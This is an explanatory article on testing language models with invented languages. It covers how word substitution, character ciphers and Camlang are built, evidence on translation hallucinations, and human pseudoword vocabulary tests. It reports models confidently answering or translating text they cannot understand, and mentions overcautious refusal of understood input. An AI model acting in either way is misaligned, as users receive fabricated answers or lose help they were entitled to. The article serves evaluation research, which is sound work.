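# Testing language models with invented languages they cannot understand

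## What the test is and what it is meant to find out

A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, using patterns it learned in training from a very large body of writing. To study how such models cope with unfamiliar languages, researchers sometimes give them text in an invented language, which some papers call a synthetic language. The researchers construct this language for the test, so no text in it existed when the model was trained. Because the model cannot understand the text, the researchers know in advance what a sensible response would be and can check whether the model gives it.

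Take a word problem of the kind that fills school arithmetic books:

> Mara has 12 baskets. Each basket holds 7 apples. Mara gives 9 apples away. How many apples remain?

The answer is 75, since 12 × 7 = 84 and 84 − 9 = 75. Now put a nonsense word in place of every English word, always the same one for the same word, and leave the numerals alone:

> Velkot dus 12 tombirak. Lon pigrel safud 7 kerwom. Velkot bilgan 9 kerwom tuzep. Fen dival kerwom monsek?

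The arithmetic is unchanged, and the answer is still 75. A person given only the second version would say they couldn't read it or ask for a dictionary. A model without a translator should also say it can't read the problem, and a model with one should use it. The test is meant to detect models that instead combine the three numbers in some plausible way and confidently present the result with its working.

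### Comprehension, monitoring and policy

For this test, a model comprehends a text to the extent that its success at a task depends on what the text means. This operational definition is enough, so the test does not need to settle the old dispute over whether language models understand anything at all. One can check for the dependence by changing the text's meaning and little else. If Mara gets 9 more apples instead of giving 9 away, the correct answer changes from 75 to 93, and a model that comprehends English changes its answer to match. In the invented version, the same edit replaces a couple of nonsense words with others, and a model with no access to their meaning has no basis for changing its answer in the right direction.

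A single correct answer proves little by this standard. Ordinary school arithmetic on 12, 7 and 9 can produce only a limited set of numbers, so a model that guesses will sometimes get 75. Researchers therefore measure native success, the share of tasks that a model solves without translation or other help. *Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 63.7% of maths problems in languages with plenty of training text and 6.0% of the same kind of problem in two invented languages, Kivari and Toqal, created for the study. The 6.0% may well be due to lucky guesses.

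A reader can partly understand a text from borrowed words, names, numbers or similarities to a language they know. A Spanish speaker can follow much of a Portuguese newspaper this way. Even the nonsense problem above is partly understandable, since its three numerals and question mark suggest a sum.

Comprehension monitoring is the model's tracking of whether it understands its input. It is one kind of metacognition, the psychologists' term for thinking about one's own thinking. It is separate from the model's response policy, which is its tendency to answer, decline or seek help based on the result of that monitoring.

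A model can fail at any of these while the others work. It may read Hausa badly, fail to detect the problem and answer. It may also carry some internal signal that the text is opaque but answer anyway, because its training rewarded answers and never admissions of ignorance, or because the prompt requires a number. An observer who sees only the answer cannot tell these two cases apart, but better monitoring would help only in the first. The opposite error, a false alarm, occurs when a model understands a Swahili question but declines it out of excessive caution. And a model that sends every input to a translator, even French, will treat an invented language correctly without monitoring anything.

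### Some terms from machine learning

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model processes an enormous collection of text and adjusts its internal numerical settings to predict what comes next. Later stages use much less material to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Zero exposure to a language means that none of these stages included any text in that language.

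Models process text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list, many of them fragments of words. Software can always split an invented word like "tombirak" into fragments that the model has seen thousands of times in other words, so nonsense is input in the same way as English, and no step rejects it before it reaches the model.

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, however many people speak it. Jayarao and colleagues rank languages by their approximate number of digital speakers, a rough stand-in for the amount of text online. Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu fall in their low tier, and Bambara, Ewe, Lingala and Twi in the lowest. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025), a study of machine translation and Irish, attributes language models' poor performance in such languages to the severe shortage of training data.

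In a tool call, the model writes a short request, in a fixed format, that names a tool and the text to process. Other software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Models use search engines and calculators in the same way, but by then they have already understood the question. A model that needs a translator may not have understood its input at all, which is why Jayarao and colleagues call the decision to use one a "metacognitive judgment".

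Reinforcement learning from task reward can train such decisions without spelling them out. The model attempts each problem several times, a program compares the final answers with the known one, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Nobody labels the languages that need translation. If calling the translator leads to correct answers in Hausa, the model learns to call it more often in Hausa. Because the reward acts directly on what the model does, a change in behaviour after training does not show how much the monitoring itself has improved.

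### Fluent output from meaningless input

A fluent answer to a misread question looks like any other answer. If a model misreads "gives away" as "gets", it returns 93 with the same tidy working that it would have shown for 75. In translation, errors are even harder for the user to spot, because someone who needs a translation usually cannot check it against the original. *M^2PO* (2025), a paper on training translation models, notes that fluent output often masks both invented and missing content.

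The first widely noticed cases came from machine translation. In 2016 Google described a new neural translation system, a network that learned to translate from examples and split rare words into fragments much like today's tokens. Users soon found that it would translate things that were not language, and the linguistics blog Language Log collected examples. Its post *What a tangled web they weave* showed a Japanese katakana sequence whose translation changed from "Juice" and "News" to remarks about the fine view of the surrounding area as the sequence was repeated more times. *Electric sheep*, posted in April 2017, discussed a two-character Thai sequence that was translated as "This is how it is supposed to be" when repeated 18 to 24 times and as something different at 25.

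Random vowels worked as well as repetition. Language Log's *o ai aaa oa ueui* (2018) used a one-line script to draw 150 characters at random from the five vowels and the space. Google Translate identified the result as Hawaiian and produced English such as "you are not sure that you have to keep your eyebrows". Short strings also produced English. "aoeeaau aai" gave "lunch", and changing one letter to make "aoeeaae aai" gave "air conditioning". Some of this output may have reflected real Hawaiian. A reader pointed out that *ʻai* has to do with eating and that *ʻoe* means "you", a word that appeared constantly in the output. Because random vowels contain scraps of a real language, they are not a reliable way to make a text with no meaning.

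By the summer, the oddity had reached the business press. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*, reported on examples that Reddit users were sharing. About two years after the first vowel experiment, Language Log's *The standard deduckling* showed that new random strings still produced English sentences, this time about data values and directories.

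Language Log sketched a reasonable explanation for the nonsense output. The network maps any input to some output, and it treats input far from anything in its training the same way as a normal sentence. Almost the only other response available was to return the input unchanged, as it did with a string of about 300 e's. The blog suggested that a filter in front of the translator, trained to recognise very unlikely text, would stop most of the nonsense. By July 2021, according to Language Log's *Knowing when you don't know*, most of the repeated-character cases had gone, though the blogger could not tell whether Google had improved the translator or added a filter. The difference matters because a filter for odd strings would still let through a normal sentence in a language that the translator handles badly.

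The same post showed that speech recognition still had the fault. When a French sentence was labelled as English, Google's system transcribed it as "Recovering a pavoni to sell Breezy Novi Community, Catalyst of Celeste", and the systems from Amazon and IBM did no better. Language Log thought the right response was "huh?", because nonsensical input often means something went wrong earlier. One reader objected that a user who labels a recording as English presumably wants it treated as English. That objection is fair for a program with a single function, but weaker for an assistant that writes free text, which can make its best attempt and add that the recording sounds French.

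### From nonsense strings to real languages

These were anecdotes, picked because they were funny. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) examined the problem systematically across more than 100 language pairs. It defines hallucinations as translations with content detached from the source, and separates fluent text that bears little or no relation to the original from output that gets stuck repeating itself. The study focused on the M2M models, a family of dedicated translation systems covering 100 languages, and identified detached translations by estimating how much the source sentence contributed to the output. In translation directions with little training data, all the M2M models hallucinated in more than 10% of translations on average. Fluent, detached translations were more common there than in better-supported languages,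 where repetition was the main kind of hallucination. The source sentences were real and had known translations, so the study does not directly test how models handle text with no meaning.

The study also tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on sentences with small defects such as misspellings. These general-purpose models failed in other ways: they answered in the wrong language, added material, and sometimes declined to translate. One response wrongly claimed that a sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese because it was in English. Almost all of these failures disappeared when Guerreiro and colleagues sampled more translations, so the models could usually translate the sentences. More samples would not help with an invented language, because a model that cannot understand it would only be guessing again.

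Translation researchers generally count declining to translate as an error, and *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) includes it in its definition of hallucination. This is sensible for a real sentence with a known translation, but declining is the correct response when the language is invented and no one can translate it.

Newer systems still do badly in poorly covered languages, and they often produce a translation anyway. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested Google, Microsoft and five language models on pandemic-related text in 36 languages. They counted a language as supported if a model seldom failed to produce a translation, where failure meant blank output, a statement that it could not do the task, the wrong language, or repetition. By that measure, GPT-5.4-mini supported all 36 languages in both directions.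 Yet its translations from Dinka, a language of South Sudan, scored 17 on chrF++, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. Its translations from Swahili scored 66, and the threshold for usable text was 45. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not count as supporting Dinka, but this does not show that it was better at recognizing what it could not translate, because the measure treats an honest refusal the same as blank or garbled output.

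*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) finds that translations by language models also contain additions that are only partly detached from the source. These additions read well, which makes them harder to catch than prophecies generated from vowels. Outside translation, Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, trained detectors for 30 European languages and applied them to five open models answering questions about a given text. Hallucination rates were consistently higher in lower-resource languages. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did worst in Icelandic, with at least one hallucination in up to 60% of its answers, and larger models generally did better. Automatic detectors may also be weaker in small languages, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

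A model with access to help may not use it. Jayarao and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of web tasks in which language models never called the available translation tools in any of 14 languages, and performed much worse as a result. But those were real languages, and the models may have partly understood many of the inputs, so it is hard to say whether skipping the translator was a mistake on any given input.

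An invented language removes that doubt, provided that the researchers work in order. First they build a language whose sentences have definite meanings that a translator could recover. They then check that none of this meaning reaches the model through numerals, names, familiar word fragments or the layout of the task. Next they decide which responses to allow, since a model that may only fill in a number cannot report that it doesn't understand. They score those responses alongside responses to text that the model does understand, because otherwise a model that declined everything would get a perfect score. Finally, they work out whether a model that declined or asked for a translation had detected that it didn't understand, had merely reacted to strange-looking text, or would have done the same with any input.

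## Why use an invented language rather than a rare real one

Using a rare real language would save researchers the work of inventing one, but the scores would be harder to interpret. Many real languages have so little text online that a model can hardly have learned them, but it may still know a little. For example, a model might be given 100 four-choice questions in a rare language, with the option to decline any of them, and get 30 right out of the 95 it attempts. Guessing would get about 24 right on average, so the higher score could come from luck or from some knowledge of the language.

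Blind guessing on 95 four-option questions would produce about 24 right answers on average, and 30 or more roughly 9% of the time. So the model may have understood nothing and scored above the average for guessing by chance. It may also have understood eight questions and guessed at the other 87, which would give it almost 30 right answers on average (8 + 87/4 = 29.75). Or it may have understood just enough of every question to rule out one wrong option, which would give it about 32.

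Whether the model should have made its 95 attempts depends on which of these happened. If it understood nothing, it should have declined every question. If it understood eight questions, the other 87 attempts were mistakes, but nobody can tell which ones they were. If it could narrow down the answer to every question, answering was arguably reasonable. With 10,000 questions, researchers could rule out luck, but the same success rate would still fit both a model that fully understands a few questions and one that partly understands all of them.

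Published results are just as hard to interpret. Jayarao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions in 12 low-resource languages, with a translator available. Before any training on when to translate, the model got 49.3% right, with a translator usage rate of only 1.4%. After training with free use of the translator, it got 76.0% right, so it had clearly needed help that it wasn't using. But 49.3% is about twice the score expected from guessing among four options, so the model may have been right to skip the translator on some questions.

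If the model is known to understand none of the language, all 95 attempts in the first example would be errors of monitoring or policy, including the roughly two dozen that happened to be right.

An invented language can also be translated perfectly, because whoever built it has the dictionary. Good translation is rare for real languages with very little text. Jayarao and colleagues tried several compact translation models on Bambara, Ewe and Twi and found the output close to unusable. When a model requests a translation from such a language and still gets the answer wrong, the error may come from the translation.

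### Asking the model which languages it knows

An easier approach would be to ask the model which languages it knows and treat all others as languages it does not understand. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, tried this with five frontier models. They worded the request in 20 ways in English, from a plain question to a query from a purchasing department, and each time asked for the languages with their standard codes. They then had each model write a sentence in every language it had claimed, and ran the sentences through GlotLID, a program that identifies languages. Finally, they asked the model directly whether it could write or speak each language confirmed in this way.

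| Model | Languages listed under every wording | Languages listed under at least one wording | Languages confirmed by a sample sentence | "Yes" when asked directly about confirmed languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 187 | 134 | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | 187 | 140 | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 18 | 17 | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 183 | 134 | 64.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 7 | 41 | 35 | 70.0% |

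Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from 1 to 183 languages depending on the prompt's wording, and only English appeared in every list. When asked for codes, the model may have produced the longest lists by reciting the standard table of two-letter language codes, which has a little over 180 entries, rather than by describing its own abilities. The drop from claimed to confirmed languages should also be read cautiously, because GlotLID gave the exact expected code for only 81.4% of genuine samples when Mukherjee and colleagues checked it. Neither point explains why the lists change so much with the wording.

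Asking a model whether it knows a language does not fix the problem. Llama 4 Maverick answered "No" when asked whether it could write or speak Welsh, but when given an instruction in Welsh to translate "Wyt ti'n byw yma?", it correctly returned "Do you live here?". The translation shows only that the model can read Welsh, so its "No" may have been correct. However, it also answered "No" for more than a third of the languages in which it had already written a recognisable sentence.

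Another example from the paper shows how hard it is to find a real language that a model does not understand. Qwen 3.5 answered "no" when asked whether it knew Banjar, a language of Borneo, and then translated the Banjar sentence "Hari ini adalah hari pertama Nin di sekolah" as "Today is Nin's first day at school". The sentence is also ordinary Indonesian, so a model could translate it from Indonesian alone. A researcher who relied on the model's "no" would have scored a correct translation as a reckless guess.

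The models behaved more uniformly when given tasks. Mukherjee and colleagues asked them to write short stories, hold practice conversations, translate and program across 203 languages. The share of requests that a model attempted was typically above 94% and often above 98%. Correctness was much lower. GPT-5.4 had the best translation scores, at 45 into English and 35 out of English on the 100-point chrF++ scale. The share of programs that passed their tests ranged from 59% for Qwen 3.5 to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6.

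These figures are consistent with models answering when they should not, but they don't show how often that happened. The 203 languages include French and Spanish, where a model has no reason to decline. Only the story and translation prompts gave the model the option of replying "unable to perform this task", while the programming prompt requested only code. A translation system produced the non-English prompts, and its estimated quality was lowest for the languages with the least data, so some failures may have resulted from garbled prompts. Most importantly, a poor translation from a rare language may still be useful. Mukherjee and colleagues want models to refuse openly when they cannot reliably support a language, and to suggest a better-supported one or a human. They also concede that it is hard to decide when a model should refuse. A model that is strong in Spanish and Portuguese might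 follow an instruction in Mirandese, a small language of Portugal, but write Mirandese badly, so whether it should refuse depends on the task.

### The argument in six premises

Researchers cannot establish how much a model understands of a rare real language such as Banjar or Mirandese, so they invent a language to try to control this. Drawing a conclusion about language models in general from such a test requires six premises, each with a weak point.

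1. The model has had no exposure to the language. Later training can break this condition even when pretraining could not, and Jayarao and colleagues' own training data included 4,000 maths problems in Kivari and Toqal.
2. Without exposure, the model understands nothing. Numerals, names and the layout of a task can carry meaning even when every word is new.
3. Someone who understands nothing should decline or seek help. If a wrong answer costs no more than a blank, guessing is the better strategy.
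4. A model that answers anyway has failed to notice that it does not understand, or has noticed and failed to act on it. The prompt may have left it no other way to respond.
5. A model that declines has noticed that it does not understand. It may instead have reacted to surface novelty, that is, to how unusual the text looks.
6. What holds for the invented language also holds for real ones. Before training, Jayarao and colleagues' model used the translator at a rate of 43.0% on maths problems in the invented languages and only 7.3% on those in low-resource languages, so a model can treat the two very differently.

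Researchers do not need all six premises for every conclusion. To conclude that a model was wrong to answer, they need premises 1 to 4. Premise 5 matters only when the model declines and they want to credit it for noticing. A bad result is therefore easier to interpret than a good one, because it depends on fewer premises.

The argument depends most on premise 2, because if even a little meaning gets through, the invented language is no better than a rare real one. But researchers can respond by removing the numerals or changing the names and running the test again. With a real language, they would have to know what was in the training data, and Mukherjee and colleagues point out that today's models learned most of their languages from huge, uneven collections of web text that nobody assembled with those languages in mind.

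Most people who run such tests want to know what a model will do with a real language such as Hausa, and nobody needs help with an invented one like Kivari. But someone studying metacognition might care only whether a model can notice total incomprehension at all, and could accept the first five premises without any interest in the sixth.

### Imaginary words in tests for people

Language teachers faced a similar scoring problem decades ago. The quickest way to find out how many words a learner knows is to have them tick the ones they know on a list, but learners can also tick words they only half recognise, or tick every word. Yes/no vocabulary tests therefore include pseudowords, which look like words of the language but do not exist. Nobody can know a pseudoword, so a tick on one must be a mistake or a bluff.

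Psychologists first used the method with native speakers in the 1970s. In *Reading comprehension and the assessment and acquisition of word knowledge*, Anderson and Freebody (1982) developed it with native-speaking children and gave a formula for correcting the scores. In *An alternative to multiple choice vocabulary tests*, Meara and Buxton (1987) then tried it on people learning English as a foreign language.

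The correction needs two numbers. Let h be the share of real words that the learner claims to know and f the share of imaginary words. The estimated share of real words that the learner does know is then

k = (h − f) / (1 − f)

In an example from Meara and Buxton, a reader claims to know 50% of the real words and 20% of the imaginary ones. The formula lowers the estimate from 50% to 37.5%, since (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.375. On a test with 60 real words and 40 imaginary ones, this reader ticks 30 real words and 8 imaginary ones. The formula counts 22.5 of the 30 as known. The other 7.5 are a fifth of the 37.5 real words the reader does not know, the same rate at which the reader ticks imaginary words. A reader who ticks every real word and no imaginary ones still scores 100%.

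The calculation assumes that learners tick real words they do not know exactly as often as they tick imaginary ones. *Pseudowords and guessing in the Yes/No format vocabulary test* (2020) tested this assumption with 105 university students, who also had to translate the words.

 

In the paper, false claims to know pseudowords correlated above .80 with guessing on real words when the pseudowords had lexical properties similar to those of the real words. The corrected scores correlated above .70 with the translation task. How often students claimed to know a pseudoword also depended on how many real words closely resemble it.

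Meara and Buxton noticed that some imaginary words are harder to reject than others. Their word "observement" doesn't resemble any German word but could pass for French or Italian, so a French speaker may have more trouble rejecting it than a German speaker. A language invented for a model poses a similar problem, because nonsense words that resemble real ones make the text look more natural but may also convey some meaning.

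The human tests have a mixed record. Meara and Buxton gave 100 learners a yes/no test and a 25-item multiple-choice test, and the scores correlated at .703. The yes/no scores also correctly predicted the results of 21 of the 26 learners who soon took the Cambridge First Certificate, a standard English examination. In *The Application of Rasch Modelling to Yes/No Vocabulary Tests*, Shillaw found that his Japanese university students' corrected scores had almost no relationship with their results on a later proficiency test, while scores from a different statistical model correlated with those results at .42 to .48. He also points out that the correction formula can produce a negative score, which is impossible for a vocabulary size. A learner who claims to know 30% of the real words and 40% of the imaginary ones scores about −17%.

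Other scoring rules produce different results. Lextutor's *Use RANDWORDS to make a unique Yes-No test for any frequency scheme* describes a test with 20 real words and 10 imaginary ones that adds one point for each real word ticked and subtracts two for each imaginary one, so ticking everything earns zero. A learner who ticks half the real words and a fifth of the imaginary ones gets 10 − 4 = 6 points out of 20, or 30%, where the formula gives 37.5%. According to the notes to a later edition of these vocabulary tests, distributed on the website Lognostics, how to score false claims is the most important unresolved issue.

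Psychologists have used foils to study bluffing. In an overclaiming questionnaire, people rate how familiar they are with a list of names, events and terms, some of which are foils that do not exist. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) used the answers to separate what people know from how much they tend to claim. Suppose Ann claims to know 80% of the real items and 60% of the foils, and Ben claims 50% and 5%. Ann looks better informed if we count only the real items. But the gap between real items and foils is 20 points for Ann and 45 for Ben, so Ben is much better at telling them apart. Averaging the two rates gives a rough measure of the tendency to claim knowledge, which is 70% for Ann and 27.5% for Ben.

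A text in an invented language tests a language model roughly as a foil tests Ann and Ben, by exposing false claims of knowledge. The correction formula does not transfer as well, because it works best when false claims are fairly rare. In *Who check more pseudowords low level or high level students*, Stubbe, O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the weaker of their Japanese students claimed to know only 3.66% of the pseudowords, or about one in a list of 32. By contrast, the models Mukherjee and colleagues tested attempted nearly everything.

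Suppose that the model from the opening example, which attempted 95 of 100 questions in a rare language, also attempts 90 of 100 in an invented one. The formula estimates that it understands (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 50% of the rare language. If it attempts 94 of the invented questions instead, the estimate drops by two thirds, to 17%. Both figures are well above the roughly 8% that its right answers suggested. For a model that attempts nearly every question, the invented questions mainly measure its response policy and provide very little information about how well it understands the rare language.

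Answering a question is also a weaker claim than ticking a word. Someone who ticks "observement" is claiming to know the word, but a model can pick option B without claiming to understand the question. It may even write that it cannot read the question and that B is a guess, but a count of attempts would record only the choice of B.

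## Building the language

Researchers usually build an invented language by disguising text in an existing language, because the original text then serves as an exact translation. Some replace whole words and others replace single letters. The disguised text keeps its original grammar, which researchers can avoid by writing a new grammar and dictionary, though this takes far longer.

### Replacing whole words

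Word substitution puts a fixed nonsense word in place of every word of a known language. Jayarao and colleagues made Kivari and Toqal from English in this way:

1. They drew a vocabulary of 962,531 words from all their English sources. A large printed dictionary has about half as many entries, so the vocabulary must include many names, plurals and verb forms, each as a separate word.
2. They gave each word its own sequence of nonsense syllables, each made of a consonant, a vowel and a consonant. No two English words share a sequence, so the substitution also works in reverse.
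3. They matched the nonsense words to the English ones in length. If they counted letters, the match must be rough, because whole syllables of this kind only give words of 3, 6, 9 letters and so on.
4. They replaced the words of each problem but left numbers, mathematical symbols and LaTeX commands (typesetting codes for formulas) unchanged. They also left the answers alone, so the program that checks them works as it does for English.
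5. They used two independent seeds, one for each language. A seed is a number that starts a random generator. The same seed always produces the same dictionary, and a different seed produces an unrelated one.

The made-up sentences below follow the same method but do not come from Kivari or Toqal.

| English | the | old | dog | saw | 3 | dogs | near | the | gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
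| Seed 1 | vop | kir | nuf | jem | 3 | rasket | lub | vop | tomwig |
| Seed 2 | dap | hul | weg | mot | 3 | finbor | sak | dap | lezrud |

The method treats "dog" and "dogs" as separate words, so they become "nuf" and "rasket", and the plural ending disappears along with the spelling. The same happens to "walk" and "walked", or "happy" and "unhappy". Knowing what "nuf" means doesn't help someone work out what "rasket" means. No human language works like this, because its speakers would have to memorise every plural and past tense separately.

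Kivari and Toqal keep English word order exactly, so adjectives come before nouns and subjects before verbs. Words that repeat in the English also repeat in the invented language, so the most common word in a long text probably means "the". Because the two languages have the same grammar, similar results in both cannot show whether a language with a different grammar would give the same result.

A few short nonsense words will also be real words in other languages. In the table, "mot" is French for "word" and "lub" is Polish for "or", although neither is a clue to the English word it replaces.

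Jayarao and colleagues used a program as the translator. It looked up each nonsense word in the dictionary and returned the English. The model called the program with the same kind of request it used for the real translator, so it did not have to learn a separate tool. The program also preserved ambiguity. It turned "jem" back into "saw", and the model had to decide between the verb and the cutting tool, as it would in the original.

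### Replacing letters

A character cipher replaces every letter of a known language with another letter, by a fixed and reversible rule. Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *RASHID*, applied such ciphers to ten languages, including Spanish, Turkish, Hindi and Vietnamese. Let Σ be the set of letters that a language uses. The key χ is a shuffle of this set, which assigns each letter exactly one letter of the same set. To disguise a word w made of the letters c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, one applies the key to each letter in turn:

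χ(w) = χ(c₁) χ(c₂) … χ(cₙ)

Applying the inverse key χ⁻¹ in the same way recovers the original word.

Bafna and colleagues use a key for Spanish that turns "Esta es una frase de ejemplo" ("This is an example sentence") into "Okjí ok áfí plíko yo osoñztó". The key replaces every e with o, every s with k, and every a with í. They call the encoded Spanish Serra and present it to the model as a new language.

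They shuffle vowels and consonants separately. If a vowel could become a consonant, many words would turn into long, unpronounceable strings of consonants, and the text would no longer look like a language. For Hindi, Marathi and Telugu, they also shuffle a third group separately, the vowel signs that attach to consonants, because their scripts restrict where those signs can go. An alphabet with 5 vowels and 21 consonants still has 5! × 21! possible keys, or about 6 × 10²¹.

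Unlike word substitution, a character cipher keeps the original's morphology, that is, the way words are built from stems and endings. The reason follows from the formula. If a word consists of a stem u and an ending v, then

χ(uv) = χ(u) χ(v)

so the same ending always turns into the same disguised ending. The Spanish verbs "empezar" (to begin) and "trabajar" (to work) become "oñzowíl" and "jlíhísíl", and the shared ending -ar becomes -íl in both. With the same key, "perro" and "perros" (dog and dogs) would become "zolló" and "zollók". A reader who knew one could guess the other.

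The cipher also preserves word order, word lengths and how often each letter pattern occurs. In principle, a codebreaker with enough text could use those patterns to recover the original, but Bafna and colleagues checked that the model they tested could not do so in their setup. The cipher removes the visible resemblance between words, so Serra shares almost no recognisable words with Spanish and French, whereas a real Romance language shares thousands.

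People can usually recognise a name like "Madrid" in a language they don't know, but the cipher scrambles names along with everything else. Bafna and colleagues therefore find the names with a standard program before applying the key, and give the model a glossary of the disguised names. This suits their purpose of studying how well a model can learn a language from material in its prompt. They also supply word meanings, example translations and notes on grammar, all disguised with the same key. With all this material, GPT-5.1's translations into English improved but remained too poor for practical use.

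A test of comprehension monitoring would have to remove most of that help. A glossary reveals some of the meaning, and the prompt's description of Serra as "a newly discovered Romance language" states what the model is supposed to notice for itself. The cipher works just as well without these additions, but reversing the key for Serra produces Spanish, so a translator that returns English needs either a stored English version of each text or a second translation step. Starting from English avoids this problem, but the invented language then has English grammar.

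### Respelling with rules

Shuffling letters at random can damage patterns that depend on sound. In Turkish, the vowels within a word are usually either all front vowels (e, i, ö and ü) or all back vowels (a, ı, o and u), a pattern linguists call vowel harmony. The word "cümledir" ("it is a sentence") has only front vowels, but the cipher of Bafna and colleagues turns it into "qujkohöb", which mixes the back vowels u and o with the front vowel ö. They acknowledge that their method can lose vowel harmony.

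Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) needed to avoid that loss in *LINGOLY-TOO*. They respelled 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition in which school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. One puzzle is about the Turkish ending that means "without", whose vowel depends on the last vowel before it. The ending is -siz after e and i, -sız after a and ı, -suz after o and u, and -süz after ö and ü.

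The respelling may replace one pair of vowels with another, but it must keep each pair together. Suppose e and i become o and u, while o and u become a and ı. If the consonants stay the same for readability, "evsiz" (homeless) becomes "ovsuz", and "tuzsuz" (without salt) becomes "tızsız". Both still follow the Turkish rule. A student can solve the respelled puzzle with the same reasoning, but knowing Turkish no longer helps.

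Khouja and colleagues first decided which letters or letter combinations to treat as single units, so that a pair like the English "sh" would stay together. They then wrote rules for each puzzle by hand, listing the swaps that left its logic intact. A program randomly chose up to six respellings that obeyed these rules. The researchers removed the names of languages and places that might identify the source, but kept the names of people, gods and sacred places. They also kept loanwords that solvers needed as a starting point, such as Nepali "pēnsil". The benchmark has 6,995 question-answer pairs, including the originals.

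Respelling the puzzles is meant to separate reasoning from knowledge of the language. The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles and at most 0.48 on the respelled ones, which suggests that part of the higher score came from what they already knew. Unfamiliar spelling may explain some of the drop, since respelling also lowered performance by 5.7% in a trial with 172 people on six of the easier puzzles.

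These puzzles don't test whether a model notices that it does not understand, because each one supplies the examples needed to solve it, so declining to answer would be a mistake. Khouja and colleagues came closer when they removed those examples and ran the puzzles again. GPT-4o got 8% of the original questions right and 2% of the respelled ones. It answered one original Welsh puzzle from its own knowledge, correctly translating "A doctor went to Wales". But the scoring credited only exact answers, so a model that pointed out the missing information would have scored no better than one that guessed wrong.

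### Writing a new grammar and dictionary

*The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Camlang, which, unlike these disguised languages, does not inherit its sentence structure from a real one. Its designers combined features from different language families in a way that they believe no known language does, including vowel harmony like that of Turkish and consonant changes like those of Welsh. They required every feature to occur in some human language so that people could plausibly speak and learn Camlang.

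A linguistics student with experience in inventing languages led the work, and three others helped refine it. The team wrote a grammar book and a dictionary. For basic words, a program generated roots of one or two syllables that fit Camlang's sound rules, and the team built other words from these. For instance, "soruk" means "compute", and adding a prefix for the person or thing doing the action gives "pusóruk", "computer". Four linguistics students then independently translated the same English texts over three rounds, 207 sentences each, and the team revised the grammar wherever differences between the translations exposed gaps in the rules. Word overlap between the translations rose from 46 to 63 on a 100-point scale. The final grammar book has 453 sentences, and the dictionary has 1,511 entries.

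One Camlang word can express a whole English clause. "Lichéwcymyśür" means "when you are answering" and has seven parts, including "li-" for "you" and a form of "cew" ("answer"). Sound changes alter every part, so a reader cannot simply look up the pieces in the dictionary.

Liu and colleagues used Camlang to test whether models can learn a language from explicit rules, as adults do in a language course. They translated questions from a test of everyday knowledge into Camlang and gave the models its grammar book and dictionary. GPT-5 answered 98% of the questions correctly in English but only 47% in Camlang. One human participant with the same materials reached 87%, which is only a rough indication of how well people can do.

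Camlang would also work for a test of comprehension monitoring if researchers left out the grammar book and dictionary, but they would first have to remove or replace the words a model could recognise. Camlang deliberately includes 42 recognisable loanwords, such as "rajdiw" for "radio", and its word for "book", "kityb", resembles Arabic "kitāb" and Turkish "kitap". Skilled people would still have to produce the texts and translations. Since the model is not given the grammar in such a test, most of the effort that went into making the language learnable would be wasted. Camlang would mainly be useful for checking whether results from Kivari and Toqal depend on English word order.

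### Why Esperanto will not do

Hundreds of constructed languages already exist, but models may have learned some of them, because much of the writing in and about them is online. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 21 million sentences with English translations in 21 such languages. Almost 21 million of these are in Esperanto, which L. L. Zamenhof published in 1887 as an international second language. Without extra training, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 60.5 out of 100 on chrF++ when translating from Esperanto into English.

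Some constructed languages would be unsuitable for the test even if a model had never been trained on them, because their words come from real languages. The opening of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Interlingua begins "Tote le esseres human nasce libere e equal", and most English speakers can guess what it means. One model scored 68.3 on Interlingua, higher than on Esperanto. Jeong and colleagues found that open models generally scored much higher on languages with borrowed vocabulary than on those with invented words, averaging 35.2 and 14.5 respectively for translation into English.

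A low score on a language does not establish that a model had no exposure to it in training. Qwen3.5-9B scored only 9.7 on Klingon, the *Star Trek* language, which has an invented vocabulary. But when Jeong and colleagues asked for "A woman is reading" in Klingon, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both produced the exact reference translation, "laDtaH be'". The much weaker OLMo-2-7B could not translate the sentence, but it replied with "nuqneH", a well-known Klingon greeting, so its training data clearly included some Klingon.

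Even an obscure invented language may have been in a model's training data. Jeong and colleagues found only 86 translated sentences in Neo, another language invented for international use, but also collected a vocabulary of 6,790 words. Outsiders cannot check whether most models were trained on such material. To estimate exposure, Jeong and colleagues searched the pretraining text of OLMo-2, which they chose because it was the latest openly available model that allowed this.

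### Drawing a new seed

If researchers post a test set in an invented language online, later models may train on it, and the test would then no longer satisfy zero exposure for those models. Publishing the program together with its seed also exposes the dictionary, because anyone can use them to rebuild it.

Jeong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on Klingon sentences with English translations and tested it during training, which gives some idea of how much text a model needs to learn an invented language. Their token counts include only the text that the model learned to produce.

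| Training tokens | Klingon to English, chrF++ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7 |
| 16,384 | 12.7 |
| 65,536 | 20.1 |
| 262,144 | 41.8 |
| 1,048,576 | 55.4 |

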